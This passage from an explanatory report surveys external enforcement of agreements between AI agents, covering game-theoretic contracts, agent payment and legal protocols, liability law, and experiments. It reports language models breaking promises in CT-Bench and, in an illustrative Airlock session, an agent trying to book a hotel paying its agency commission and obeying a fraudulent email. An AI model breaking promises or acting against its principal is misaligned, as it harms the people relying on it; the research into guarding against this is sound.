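# Limits of external enforcement for cooperation between AI agents

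## What external enforcement is and what it needs in order to work

An AI agent is a software system that can plan and carry out tasks in open-ended settings, such as comparing products, making phone calls or buying goods online. It usually acts for a person or organisation, called its principal. Agents now also deal with other principals' agents, and some of those dealings involve promises to pay, to deliver or to keep data confidential. External enforcement is any arrangement outside the agents that penalises breaking such a promise or makes it impossible. Courts, deposits and programs that block certain actions can all do this.

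The alternative to external enforcement is to change the agents themselves, through training or instructions. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) compare this to driver training, and compare external measures to traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras, which change the driver's surroundings. They regard the two approaches as complementary.

### Two agents with different principals

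Suppose a grocery chain and a food producer each run an agent, and the two agents agree to exchange sales forecasts. A careful forecast costs 1 unit to prepare and is worth 2 to the firm that receives it. A careless one costs nothing and is worth nothing. Each firm also earns 1 from its other business, whatever the agents do. If both agents send careful forecasts, each firm ends up with 2. If both send careless ones, each ends up with 1. If one agent sends a careless forecast and receives a careful one, its firm ends up with 3 and the other firm with 0.

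Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma. Here, cooperating means sending a careful forecast, and defecting, which benefits oneself at the other party's expense, means sending a careless one. The outcomes are (2,2) if both cooperate, (0,3) or (3,0) if only one does, and (1,1) if neither does. Each agent gets more by defecting, whether the other cooperates (3 instead of 2) or defects (1 instead of 0), so two agents that each pursue their own principal's interest will both defect. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies in which no party can gain by changing only its own. The prisoner's dilemma is an example of a social dilemma, a situation in which each party gains by not cooperating even though all are better off if all cooperate.

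The two firms lack a way to make a credible promise. Better communication would not help them, because, as *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) points out, the players in a prisoner's dilemma already know everything about the game. The promise also has to be conditional. If the grocery chain's agent bound itself to cooperate unconditionally, the producer's agent would defect and get 3. If it bound itself to cooperate if and only if the producer's agent did, the producer's agent would get 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so it would cooperate.

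Dafoe and colleagues use the term commitment device for anything that compels a party to keep such a promise. A "soft" device changes the payoffs of the options, for example by adding a penalty, while a "hard" device removes an option. They add that a conditional commitment is usually hard for one party to set up alone, which may be why most of those in use, including legal contracts, require several parties to consent.

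### How a fine changes the choice

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Get It in Writing*, worked through a soft device for this game. (Their payoffs are the ones above minus 3, which doesn't affect the reasoning.) Before playing, the agents can sign a contract under which an agent that defects pays the other 1.5. If both defect, the payments cancel.

| Grocery chain's agent | Producer's agent | Payoffs without the contract | Payoffs with the contract |
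|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Cooperates | Defects | 0, 3 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 3, 0 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| Defects | Defects | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

With the contract in force, an agent facing a cooperator gets 2 by cooperating and 1.5 by defecting. An agent facing a defector gets 1.5 by cooperating, since it receives the fine, and 1 by defecting. Cooperation is now the better choice whatever the other agent does, so mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium. Neither agent has to sign, but each can foresee that refusing leads to 1 and signing leads to 2, so even purely selfish agents will accept the contract.

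Any fine above 1, the amount an agent gains by defecting, would work as well as 1.5. With a fine of size *f*, cooperation beats defection against a cooperator if 2 > 3 − *f*, which simplifies to *f* > 1, and the same condition applies against a defector. The requirement would not change if the enforcer kept the fine instead of paying it to the injured party as compensation, because the defector's loss is what deters defection.

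A contract can end the dilemma without sharing the benefit evenly. Christoffersen and colleagues also allow a payment at signing, and in the equilibrium of their model the agent that proposes the contract keeps the entire gain. In the forecast example, the grocery chain's agent could ask for a payment of 1 in return for signing. The chain would then finish with 3 and the producer with 1, which is what the producer would have had without a contract.

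Christoffersen and colleagues proved a general version of this argument for fully observed Markov games, which pass through a series of states as the agents act, with every agent able to see the current state. If one agent proposes the contract and has a rich enough set of contracts to choose from, every subgame-perfect equilibrium (one in which no agent's strategy relies on a threat it would not carry out) gives the agents the highest possible total payoff. This guarantee no longer holds if two or more agents can make proposals. It also requires agents to commit in advance. If they can only give each other part of their reward whenever they like, the equilibria are the same as without transfers, because nothing obliges them to give.

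### Five conditions

In this model the computer changes each agent's reward directly, so the agents have no way to "break" a contract, as Christoffersen and colleagues remark. They can defect, but the payment follows automatically. Outside the model, somebody has to notice the careless forecast, establish that it was careless and collect the money. The fine can work there only if five conditions hold.

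1. The parties can write the term. The contract has to distinguish a careful forecast from a careless one in every situation that matters. The general proof allows contracts that name a different payment for every combination of state and actions. For their experiments the researchers wrote simpler rules by hand, such as a fixed payment for each piece of waste that an agent removes from a river.
2. The injured party can prove a breach. The producer may be quite sure that the forecast was careless and still have nothing to show an arbitrator. In the model, the contract responds either to everyone's actions or to a resulting state that reveals who deviated.
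3. Nobody will waive the penalty. Once the breach has happened, the two firms may find it more convenient to strike a new bargain than to go through with the fine, and an agent that expects this has little to fear. The model gives agents no move that cancels a contract they have signed.
4. The enforcer can reach the offender. It must know which firm stands behind the agent and be able to get at that firm's money. Agents in a Markov game cannot leave it or come back under another name.
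5. The enforcer is strong enough to impose a penalty larger than the gain from defection. In the forecast example that means more than 1. The general proof allows transfers of up to *R*/(1 − *γ*), where *R* is the largest reward available in a single step and *γ* is the factor by which agents discount each later step. That sum equals the value of receiving the largest reward at every step forever. An escrow account, which holds a party's money until the agreed conditions are met, can take no more than the party put into it.

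Several small weaknesses can together make enforcement fail. Suppose, for illustration, that the term covers the case, the defection can be proved, the enforcer is willing to collect the fine, and the enforcer can reach the offender, each with a 90 per cent chance. If these chances are independent, the firm that defects pays in about 66 per cent of cases. A fine of 1.5 then averages 0.98, slightly less than the 1 that defection gains, so an agent that cares only about averages will defect. Any fine above about 1.52 would deter it. But if the offender pays only one time in five, the fine has to exceed 5, which is more than the highest payoff in the game. If the parties cannot write the term at all, no fine is large enough to deter defection.

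Hard devices avoid some of these difficulties. A program could hold both forecasts and release them only when both have arrived, so neither side could take the other's forecast without sending its own. Nobody has to collect a fine afterwards, so the will to punish and the size of the penalty no longer matter. But the program still needs a written test of what counts as careful, and data to run the test on.

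### The infrastructure under construction

Cooperation infrastructure means the shared systems that provide external enforcement or the information it depends on. Chan and colleagues catalogued such systems for AI agents early on, when much of the catalogue was still a research agenda. They group the systems by function: attributing actions to agents and their users, shaping how agents interact, and remedying harm.

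Attribution mostly concerns reaching the offender. Identity binding authenticates a person or company and links that identity to an agent or its actions, much as a licence plate links a car to its owner. A trusted intermediary could keep the identity private and release it when somebody brings a legal claim. An agent ID is a unique identifier for one running copy of an agent. It would let others follow that copy across services, whereas an ordinary login token belongs to a single service. An ID could also carry certificates, for example about the tools an agent can use or how it handles confidential data.

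Certificates are only as reliable as the bodies that issue them. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies but often did not check them. They cite evidence that sites with a TRUSTe certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one.

Chan and colleagues list several devices for committing agents to an agreement. Besides escrow and ordinary legal contracts, they mention assurance contracts, in which pledges take effect only if enough people pledge, as on the funding site Kickstarter. They expect the quickest progress from smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that make a payment automatically when a stated condition is met. One agent can publish such a program and the other can inspect it before relying on it. But many agreements concern facts in the physical world, such as the condition of a building, and a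 smart contract cannot respond to a fact that no reliable digital source reports. It is also unclear how dependably an agent built on a language model will respond to threats of legal action. If a device works by altering the agent, a user may be able to avoid it by switching the agent off.

Some infrastructure operates after the event. Rollbacks reverse an agent's actions, as banks already reverse fraudulent payments. Two users could let their agents trade on the understanding that the payment will be reversed if a neutral monitor finds that one agent manipulated the other into the deal. Reputation systems work differently. Dafoe and colleagues describe a good reputation as an asset that its owner puts up as collateral. This is close to how cooperation can arise without any enforcer when parties expect to deal with each other again.

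Payment systems for agents are already in use. A draft website for the Legal Context Protocol, a standard for recording the terms of agents' deals, groups them by task. Two of them, x402 and the Machine Payments Protocol, move money. ACP, UCP and AP2 handle checkout and the delegation of payment, while Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay verify agents and their authority to spend. According to the site, all of these systems leave disputes for someone else to resolve. The protocol's makers hope to fill that gap, so they have an interest in this claim.

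Industry is setting most of the rules for AI agents. *AI Agents Are Buying Things Online* (International Business Times, August 2026) reported that a 40-member industry body governs the standard that agents use to spend money, and that the US government had issued no rules of its own. *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that rival AI companies are also working together on common protocols for agents.

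The American Arbitration Association, which administers private dispute resolution, and the technology company Integra Ledger launched the Legal Context Protocol on June 24, 2026. Google, IBM and the payments company Circle are among the founding contributors. The association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* describes how an agent retrieves the terms of a transaction before committing and checks them against a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from the exact text. If the agent goes ahead, the fingerprint becomes part of the payment record and each side keeps a copy of the terms. In a later dispute, either side can recompute the fingerprint from its copy and show that it matches the one in the payment record. The parties can also choose the governing law and the process for settling disputes.

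The protocol helps prove what each party promised, but not whether it kept that promise. If the grocery chain and the producer used it, neither could later deny what it had promised about its forecast, but the record would not show whether the forecast was in fact careful. The American Arbitration Association itself says that the protocol makes an agreement provable but does not make it enforceable. The protocol also does not stop a transaction from going through. The draft design includes links to escrow and dispute resolution only at the highest of four optional levels.

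### Who is liable when an agent breaks an agreement

An agreement between two agents can be a valid contract. The American Arbitration Association points to the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a US model statute, which allows electronic agents to form contracts even if no individual reviewed their actions or the resulting terms. A 2024 model law from UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, applies the same principle to cross-border business.

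The agent itself, however, is not a party to the contract, because it is not a legal person. The word "agent" causes some confusion because in common law it means a person who agrees to act on a principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and who can be liable for losses. *A Warning on Agentic AI* (Mik, 2026) reviews a forthcoming article by Deborah DeMott, who wrote the American Law Institute's current restatement of agency law. DeMott argues that an AI agent is a tool, made by its developer and deployed by its user, and is the legal agent of neither. On this view, it has no legal capacity, and only a legislature can give it any, however technically sophisticated it becomes.

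DeMott suggests that courts could still borrow the doctrine of apparent authority, which protects outsiders who reasonably believe that somebody is entitled to act for a company. Mik doubts it would often apply, because a customer dealing with a company's shopping bot may not think of the bot and the company as separate parties. In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal treated the airline's chatbot as part of its website. Mik also thinks the doctrine may be unnecessary, because the user is liable anyway if the agent is a tool. On either view, the claim is ultimately against a person or a company.

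English lawyers have come to a similar conclusion. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that clarifies how existing law applies to new technology, published its final statement on AI harms in July 2026. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, AI systems have no legal personality and cannot be liable, and existing English law can generally allocate responsibility without a special regime. The statement deals with unintended harm, and Pinsent Masons, another law firm, noted that the earlier draft does not bind the courts. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports that a state legislator has proposed a bill to confirm that AI is not a person and cannot serve as a shield from criminal liability. Chan and colleagues cite a dissenting argument by Salib and Goldstein that sufficiently capable future agents should have legal rights.

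For now, then, a fine of 1.5 has to come out of a principal's account. This is why identity binding matters so much, since a judgment can't be collected if nobody can trace the agent to a firm. Because the principal pays, the fine deters the agent only indirectly. It will change what the agent does if the agent gives weight to its principal's losses, or if the principal responds by changing the agent's instructions or replacing it.

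The next section covers how agreements fare when all five conditions hold. The sections after it cover what happens when each condition fails, taking them in turn.

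## How well enforced agreements work when those conditions hold

Most of the evidence on enforced agreements between AI agents comes from computer games with the five conditions built in. The program observes every move, makes the agreed payments itself and gives the agents no way to leave. These games measure how much cooperation enforcement produces when it never fails, but they reveal little about how well a court or an escrow service would perform.

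### Contracts between learning agents

Christoffersen and colleagues, who devised the fine of 1.5 in the forecast example, first circulated their theorem in 2022. They prove it by constructing a contract. The proposing agent picks the plan with the highest total payoff and adds a fine large enough to remove any gain from deviating from the plan. It then sets the payments at signing so that every other agent is exactly as well off as it would be without a contract. The proposer cannot do better, because no other plan creates a larger surplus for it to keep.

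The contract doesn't need a record of everyone's actions if each kind of deviation has a distinct, observable result. Suppose a careless forecast by the producer always left the grocery chain with empty shelves, and a careless forecast by the chain always left the producer with unsold stock. The contract could then refer only to empty shelves and unsold stock.

The researchers also tested whether agents can learn to use contracts. They trained groups of two, four and eight agents by reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error to earn more reward. In one of the five games, an ambulance approaches a merging road behind several slower cars. The ambulance loses 100 points for every time step it spends on the road, while each car loses only 1. A car loses time by giving way, so no car would accept an agreement that required this and offered nothing in return. Under the contract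 in the experiment, the ambulance transferred reward to each car according to how far behind the ambulance it stayed. Total reward was then much higher than when the agents trained selfishly without contracts.

Ordinary training was not enough in the more complicated games, probably because agents settled on poor contracts before they had learned how to act under better ones. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore trained the agents under random contracts first and let them learn what to propose afterwards. Contracting then almost always did at least as well in those games as a single controller that maximised everyone's reward. It did worse only in a two-agent apple-harvesting game, which had enough apples for both agents and hardly any dilemma. However, the agents had little to negotiate because they chose only one number in each contract, such as the rate of the ambulance's payment.

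Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) proposed an agreement about earnings rather than actions. Before the game, each agent commits to hand over a fixed share of whatever it earns. In the forecast example, a careful forecast costs the sender's firm 1 and earns the other firm 2. If each firm keeps a share *s* of its own earnings and receives 1 − *s* of the other's, a careful forecast costs the sender *s* and brings back 2(1 − *s*). The sender gains if *s* is below two thirds, so the firms can end the dilemma by each giving up slightly more than a third of their earnings. An enforcer would need to inspect the firms' accounts but could ignore the forecasts. The share given up may have to be much larger in large groups, and in some games the participants would have to share almost everything they earn. Willis and colleagues left open how to make the commitment binding.

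### Language models in four social dilemmas

A language model can read an agreement it has never seen before and write one of its own, so it does not need separate training for each kind of contract. This allowed Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, to compare several ways of supporting cooperation on the same agents. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning switched on and one without. All of these models date from 2024 or 2025. The researchers told each of them to maximise its own points, and collected more than 50,000 decisions in four games:

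- Prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs are the same as in the forecast example.
- Public goods game. Each of three players has 1 unit and decides whether to put it into a pot. The pot grows by half and the players split it equally, so a contribution of 1 returns only 0.5 to the contributor.
- Traveller's dilemma. Two players each name a price from 2 to 5. Both receive the lower price, and if the prices differ, the player who named the higher one also pays 2 to the other. Undercutting the other player by 1 is profitable until both reach 2.
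- Trust game. One player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the returns. If they invest and share, both get 10. If the second player keeps the returns, it gets 20 and the investor gets nothing. If they neither invest nor share, both get 4.

The researchers ran each game without any support for cooperation and then with each of four mechanisms. Two of these need no enforcer. Under repetition, the same players keep meeting, with an 80 per cent chance of another round each time, and can see the last three rounds. Under reputation, each player gets a new partner every round and sees that partner's recent record. A fuller version also shows how the partner's earlier partners had behaved, and how those players' own earlier partners had behaved.

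The other two mechanisms need an outside party. Under mediation, a player can let a third party choose its move according to a rule that everyone knows in advance. In the forecast example, a good rule would be to send careful forecasts if both agents delegate, and a careless one for the delegating agent if only one does. Delegating is then never the worse choice. If the other agent delegates, an agent gets 2 by delegating too and at most 1 by acting alone. If the other agent acts alone, delegating has the same result as defecting. Under contracting, the players agree on payments that depend on what they do, such as the fine of 1.5.

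The models wrote the mediators' rules and the contracts themselves. Each player proposed one and voted for all the proposals it approved of. Each player then decided whether to delegate to the winning mediator or sign the winning contract.

Tewolde and colleagues proved that all four mechanisms can solve these dilemmas in principle. If every player strictly prefers some outcome of a game to one of the game's equilibria, each mechanism makes it possible to reach that outcome in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. For repetition and the fuller version of reputation, this requires a high enough chance of another round. The result is weaker than that of Christoffersen and colleagues, in which every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the highest total payoff. In Tewolde and colleagues' setting, universal defection remains an equilibrium, because an agent that expects the others to reject the contract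 and defect gains nothing by behaving differently.

Experiments are needed to show whether language models find the better equilibrium. The following table gives payoffs averaged over the four games, scaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Average score with all six models equally common | Average score after selection |
|---|---|---|
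| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.321 | not calculated |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.227 | not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracting | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Without a mechanism, the newer models defected almost every time, whether or not they reasoned first. Only GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, cooperated about half the time, but it contributed to the public goods game in about a fifth of cases. With contracts, the same models obtained 80 per cent of the possible gain.

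The models could mostly write contracts that work. In the public goods game, 94 per cent of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the other players did, and 81 per cent did so in the prisoner's dilemma. The trust game was harder, with 83 per cent of Claude's proposals succeeding and 50 to 67 per cent of the other models'. A few bad proposals did little damage, since the players needed only one good contract and could vote for it.

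The gains were uneven. Under contracting, the version of Gemini without reasoning scored 1.138, Claude 0.557 and GPT-4o 0.450. A score can exceed 1 because a contract can move payoffs between players, leaving one with more than it would get if everyone simply cooperated. Tewolde and colleagues observed that Claude was sometimes too generous under contracts, which means an agent can cooperate reliably and still serve its principal badly.

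Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that the models handled contracts much better than reputation because contracts are easier to understand. A contract states the new payoffs, and with a mediator the agent only has to decide whether to delegate. Under a reputation system, the agent has to interpret a history and guess what it predicts. Consistent with this, the models scored lower when they received the fuller record. Their written reasoning also mentioned uncertainty about other players' intentions far more often under reputation than under the other mechanisms.

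The right-hand column of the table gives results from a simulation of competition between models. If users copy the agents that earn most and drop those that earn least, cooperative agents might disappear. The simulation began with equal shares of all six models, and in each of 1,000 steps the models that earned more than average became more common. Without a mechanism, GPT-4o died out, and the little cooperation there had been disappeared with it. With repetition, mediation or contracting, the average score rose almost to 1, because the models that cooperated successfully earned the most and spread.

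This is probably the best argument for changing the agents' surroundings instead of relying on their character. A developer can train an agent to be generous, but its users may replace it if generosity costs them money. Under an enforced contract, cooperating earns them money. The same column also limits the argument, because after selection, repetition did practically as well as contracting and needed no enforcer. Where agents expect to keep dealing with each other, contracts may therefore help mainly while some of the agents are still weak or uncooperative.

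Tewolde warns that the study compares particular implementations and does not settle which kind of mechanism is best. The proposal and voting procedure may have helped mediation and contracting, while the reputation systems gave the models no way to agree on how to judge a record. The margins are also wide. Repetition scored 0.587 ± 0.141 and mediation 0.695 ± 0.082, so their order could easily change in another set of games.

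### Contracts that models negotiate themselves

In a two-by-two game, what the contract should cover is obvious. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder task, in which the agents had to work out which promises they needed from each other. In its benchmark, CT-Bench, two copies of the same language model start in one corner of a four-by-four board and try to reach the opposite corner. Half the squares between the start and the goal are red and half are blue, and a player must give up a chip of the matching colour to enter one. One player starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue ones. Reaching the goal earns 20 points plus 5 for each chip left over.

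A player can make a non-binding promise to pay for the other player's later move onto a square, in return for the same favour. The six models in the study were GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama Maverick, Llama Scout, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-30B. On average they failed to keep 32 per cent of these promises, either by choice or because they had run out of chips. The rate ranged from 1 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 per cent for Qwen3-30B.

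In some games the players could negotiate a binding contract before the first move, naming squares that each would pay for. Wyse and colleagues compared two forms of it. In the first, another language model acted as judge and converted the negotiated agreement into computer-readable terms, which both players had to confirm. The game then transferred the chips automatically, and a player who could not pay scored zero. In the second, the conversation itself served as the contract, and the judge reread it at every turn to decide whether it covered the proposed move.

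The clearest test used boards on which neither player could finish without two chips from the other. Both players reached the goal in 61 per cent of games without a contract, 79 per cent with a contract in code, and 46 per cent with a contract in ordinary language.

The judge made only 3 errors in 1,155 approved moves, so its accuracy was not the problem. Both kinds of contract also covered about the same number of squares, roughly 2.6 per game. The two players together needed four chips from each other, so they usually had to arrange further exchanges after signing. Players with a contract in code proposed 3.0 of these per game, compared with 1.4 for players with a contract in ordinary language. When players with an ordinary-language contract declined to trade, they cited the contract as their reason 94 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for players with a code contract. The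 models seem to have treated an insufficient agreement as if it covered everything they needed. Even a perfect enforcer cannot prevent this, because the players are keeping the contract.

Contracts in code helped some models much more than others. Across all types of board, the share of games in which both players finished rose from 43 to 76 per cent for GPT-4.1, from 44 to 80 per cent for Qwen3-235B and from 26 to 68 per cent for Qwen3-30B. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved slightly, from 82 to 86 per cent, and the two Llama models did not improve. Llama Maverick already succeeded in 95 per cent of games without a contract.

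Players also had less to gain from a contract when they could swap chips on the spot. In that version of the game, players who depended on each other earned 93 per cent of the highest possible joint score without one. This is consistent with enforcement mattering mostly when one side has to perform first and wait for the other.

On 40 of the 80 boards, one player could reach the goal alone and the other could not. Contracts in code raised the weaker player's average reward by 68 per cent and did not significantly change the stronger player's. The stronger player could have demanded something for its help, but about half of these contracts had each side pay for the same number of squares. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the models failed to spot better deals because finding one requires planning a new route and the contract together.

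A third type of contract, in which players promised each other points for reaching the goal, made it easier to get points in return for help. On 39 per cent of the unequal boards, only one player was promised any points. In a separate test with GPT-4.1, the stronger player was promised a net 12.9 points when the players could see each other's position and chips, and 5.1 when they could not. Deals that left both players better off than they could have been alone were still rare, occurring on none of the unequal boards without a contract, 6 per cent with a contract about squares and 10 per cent with a contract about points. A principal who can manage alone would therefore have little reason to pay for such a system.

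These figures come from one game per board and contract type for each model, or five for GPT-4.1. Each model played only against itself, so the figures don't show how a strong negotiator would treat a weak one.

### Proof before every action

In all these experiments, enforcement worked only as far as the agents understood the incentives. GPT-4o scored 0.450 under contracting even though every payment was automatic. A hard device, which removes an option, does not rely on that understanding.

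*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) presents a hard device for agents that make bookings, pay bills and send documents. Before each action, the agent has to supply a mathematical proof that the action keeps to the contract. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and carries out the action only if the proof is correct. Finding a proof may take a lot of work, but checking one is mechanical, much as checking a solved puzzle is easier than solving it. The agent does the work of finding the proof, and nobody has to trust the agent because the Airlock checks the result.

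Their main example is a family that hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The contract has three constraints:

- The agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, including fees.
- It may send the family's passport only to the designated consulate.
- It may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

No formula can determine whether a hotel is good enough, so the parties choose a language model and a prompt in advance and agree to accept the model's ratings. The agency earns a fee of 300 euros, separate from the travel budget, once all three nights have confirmed bookings and the consulate has granted the visa. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass first, the family gets the fee back.

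An illustrative session runs as follows.

1. Both parties verify which software the Airlock is running. The Airlock takes custody of the passport and holds the 300 euros in escrow. The agent works inside a sealed environment and can affect the outside world only through the Airlock's tools, which rate hotels, book them, download mail, send the passport and claim the fee.
2. The agent tries to book the Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating yet, so no valid proof exists and the Airlock rejects the booking. The agent requests a rating and receives a 5. It asks again and receives the same 5, because the first answer stays on record.
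3. The agent requests a rating for the Hotel Aurora and receives an 8. It submits a booking for at most 900 euros, with a proof that the rating is high enough and that total spending stays within 2,000 euros. The Airlock accepts the proof and makes the booking, which leaves 1,100 euros for the other nights.
4. The agent downloads an email that claims to come from the visa office and asks for the passport at a new address. The agent tries to send it there. The address is not the consulate's, so the Airlock rejects the action.
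5. The agent claims the fee while the visa is still pending, and the Airlock rejects the claim. Later, with the rooms booked and the visa granted, the agent proves that the job is complete. The Airlock releases the 300 euros without asking the family.

The proof must cover everything that might happen, including events the agent cannot see. Let *C* be the set of states that satisfy the contract, where a state records such things as money committed, hotels booked and documents sent. The agent must prove that if it acts from any state *s* in *C* that fits what it can see, every state *s*′ that the action could lead to is also in *C*. This includes states in the middle of the action, such as a payment in progress. The Airlock writes the statement to be proved, so the agent cannot substitute an easier one. Because the world keeps changing while the agent works on the proof, the statement also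 allows for a set number of the Airlock's own routine steps during that time.

From this it follows that no sequence of actions can break the contract. The contract takes effect only in a state that belongs to *C*. Every action with an accepted proof keeps the system in *C*, and so do the Airlock's routine steps, which also end the contract in time if the deadline approaches. Ciliberto and colleagues proved four guarantees for contracts of this kind, and provide versions of their proofs that a computer can check:

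- The constraints hold at every moment from the start of the contract until it closes.
- Payment of the fee begins only if the job is complete at that moment.
- The refund procedure runs only if one of the agreed reasons for ending the contract has occurred.
- If there is a deadline, either payment or the refund procedure begins by then.

The guarantees hold whatever the agent's intentions, even if it works for the other side, makes mistakes or has been taken over by a fraudulent email. In the example, the Airlock stops the two actions because the agent cannot prove that they comply, even though it detects neither the commission nor the fraud. The guarantees do depend on the checker, the seal around the agent and a reliable match between the Airlock's records and the world.

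The agreement also protects the agency. In an ordinary arrangement, the family could refuse to pay after the agency booked the trip, or the agency could take the money and do nothing. Enforcement removes the need for one side to perform first and trust the other, which was the problem behind the broken promises in CT-Bench.

The family is not guaranteed a holiday. If the agent fails to find a proof in time or stops working, the family gets its refund but no trip. Within the constraints, the agent still decides how much effort to put into finding a good hotel. The Airlock would enforce a badly written contract as strictly as a good one.

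So far the construction covers one agent under one contract, and its designers have not measured how often agents would find the necessary proofs or how much the system would cost to run. They recommend that any trial count completed tasks as well as violations, because an Airlock that rejected every request would allow no violations but complete no tasks.

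## Contracts that cannot cover every situation

An enforcer can apply only the terms that the parties wrote, and most contracts are incomplete. A contract is incomplete if it does not specify what to do in some situation that matters, or if it requires the same action in situations that call for different ones. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for 200 dollars. The parties probably do not mean that the seller must deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas, but the promise includes neither exception.

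### Why contracts have gaps

Some gaps exist because nobody thought of the event. The grocery chain and the food producer from the forecast example might agree on what to do in ordinary weeks, holidays and strikes, and then face a product recall that neither had considered. The parties leave other gaps to save money, because each extra clause takes thought, drafting and negotiation, and a clause about a rare event may cost more than it is likely to save. Complicated terms can also lead to more disputes and mistakes by courts.

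Contracts are also limited by what the firms can define in words. The two firms may know that some weeks call for a different forecast but be unable to define those weeks in a way that an outsider would apply correctly. They then have to write one rule for all weeks. They may also leave out of the contract facts that both can see but neither can prove, a problem the next section covers.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also list cases in which the parties could close a gap but prefer not to. They may expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate then or let an arbitrator decide. One party may keep quiet about a risk because asking for a clause would reveal it. For example, a seller who asks what happens if its factory closes tells the buyer that the factory might close. Some parties also leave a term vague on purpose so that they can respond if the other side misbehaves in a way no contract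 can cover.

### The hold-up problem

A gap in a contract can do damage even if both parties later fill it sensibly. Suppose the producer can adapt its factory, at a cost of 6, to make a new product worth 10 to the grocery chain, for a joint gain of 4. The firms cannot describe the product in advance because it depends on what customers will want next year. They therefore leave the price open and bargain over it once the product is ready, splitting the value evenly.

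By then the producer has already spent the 6 and cannot get it back. If the product is worth nothing to anyone else, the two firms bargain over the full 10, and each gets 5. The producer is then 1 worse off than if it had never invested. It can foresee this, so it does not invest, and the joint gain of 4 is lost.

Economists call this the hold-up problem. Both firms would gain from any price between 6 and 10, and at a price of 8 each would gain 2. But the chain's promise to pay 8 is worth little if the contract cannot identify the product, because once the product exists, the chain can refuse to pay more than 5. A stronger enforcer would not help, since the chain is not breaking any term of the contract.

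The firms could solve the problem if they could at least write the investment into the contract. The chain might pay 3 in advance, once the producer proved that it had adapted its factory. After the later bargain, the producer would have 3 + 5 − 6 = 2 and the chain 5 − 3 = 2. But a contract can usually cover only part of an investment. For instance, it can require the producer to buy a certain machine, but not to think hard about how to use it.

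Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore developed the formal theory of incomplete contracts in papers published in 1986 and 1990. Hart's Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), illustrates it with a power plant built next to a coal mine. The supply contract requires pure coal but cannot list every possible impurity. Ten years later, the mine can save money by supplying coal with a high ash content, which is expensive for the plant to burn. The contract allows this, and the plant has no other mine nearby, so the mine can charge a high price for switching to cleaner coal. An owner who expects this may build the plant halfway between several mines, even though transport will then cost more.

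The three economists concluded that it matters who has the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. They call this right residual control and identify it with ownership. If the power plant buys the mine, it can order cleaner coal. But the mine's manager then has less reason to look for better ways of running the mine, because the plant's owner can veto them or take some of the benefit.

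In the forecast firms' case, the producer's share depends on who owns the recipe for the new product. Suppose the producer owns it and could sell the product elsewhere for 4. The firms then bargain only over the remaining 6, so the producer gets 4 + 3 = 7, enough to cover its investment. If the chain owned the recipe, the producer would have nowhere else to sell and would get 5. The same reasoning applies to ownership of the data, software and accounts that AI agents work with.

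### The objection that payoffs are enough

The hold-up argument assumes that the producer cannot describe the product but can foresee that it will receive only 5. In *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, Maskin and Tirole (1999) argued that parties who can foresee this much can also write a better contract, because they need to agree in advance only on payoffs and can fill in the physical details later. In a survey, Tirole (1999) described an underlying tension in the theory, which treats the parties as rational yet assumes that the costs of writing terms prevent them from contracting well.

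One of Maskin and Tirole's examples fits the case above. The contract leaves it to the producer to describe the product when the time comes. The chain will then either accept the product and pay 10 or reject it and pay nothing. The chain would reject anything worth less than 10, so the producer offers the right product. Because the producer will receive the full 10, it is willing to invest 6. The chain can take its share of the gain at signing, for example through a payment of 2 from the producer, which leaves each firm with 2.

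This works only if a rejection is final. If the chain can reject the offer and then reopen negotiations, the price falls back to 5.

A harder case arises when the price should depend on something that both firms will learn but neither can prove, such as the producer's cost of making the product. Hart describes a procedure, based on Maskin and Tirole's work, that gets the producer to reveal the cost:

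1. The producer announces its cost. If the chain accepts the figure, the firms use it to calculate the price.
2. If the chain thinks the figure is too high, it names a lower one. The producer then pays a large fine to a third party.
3. The producer chooses whether to supply at a price halfway between the two figures. If it supplies, the chain receives the fine. If it refuses, the chain must pay a fine of the same size to the third party.

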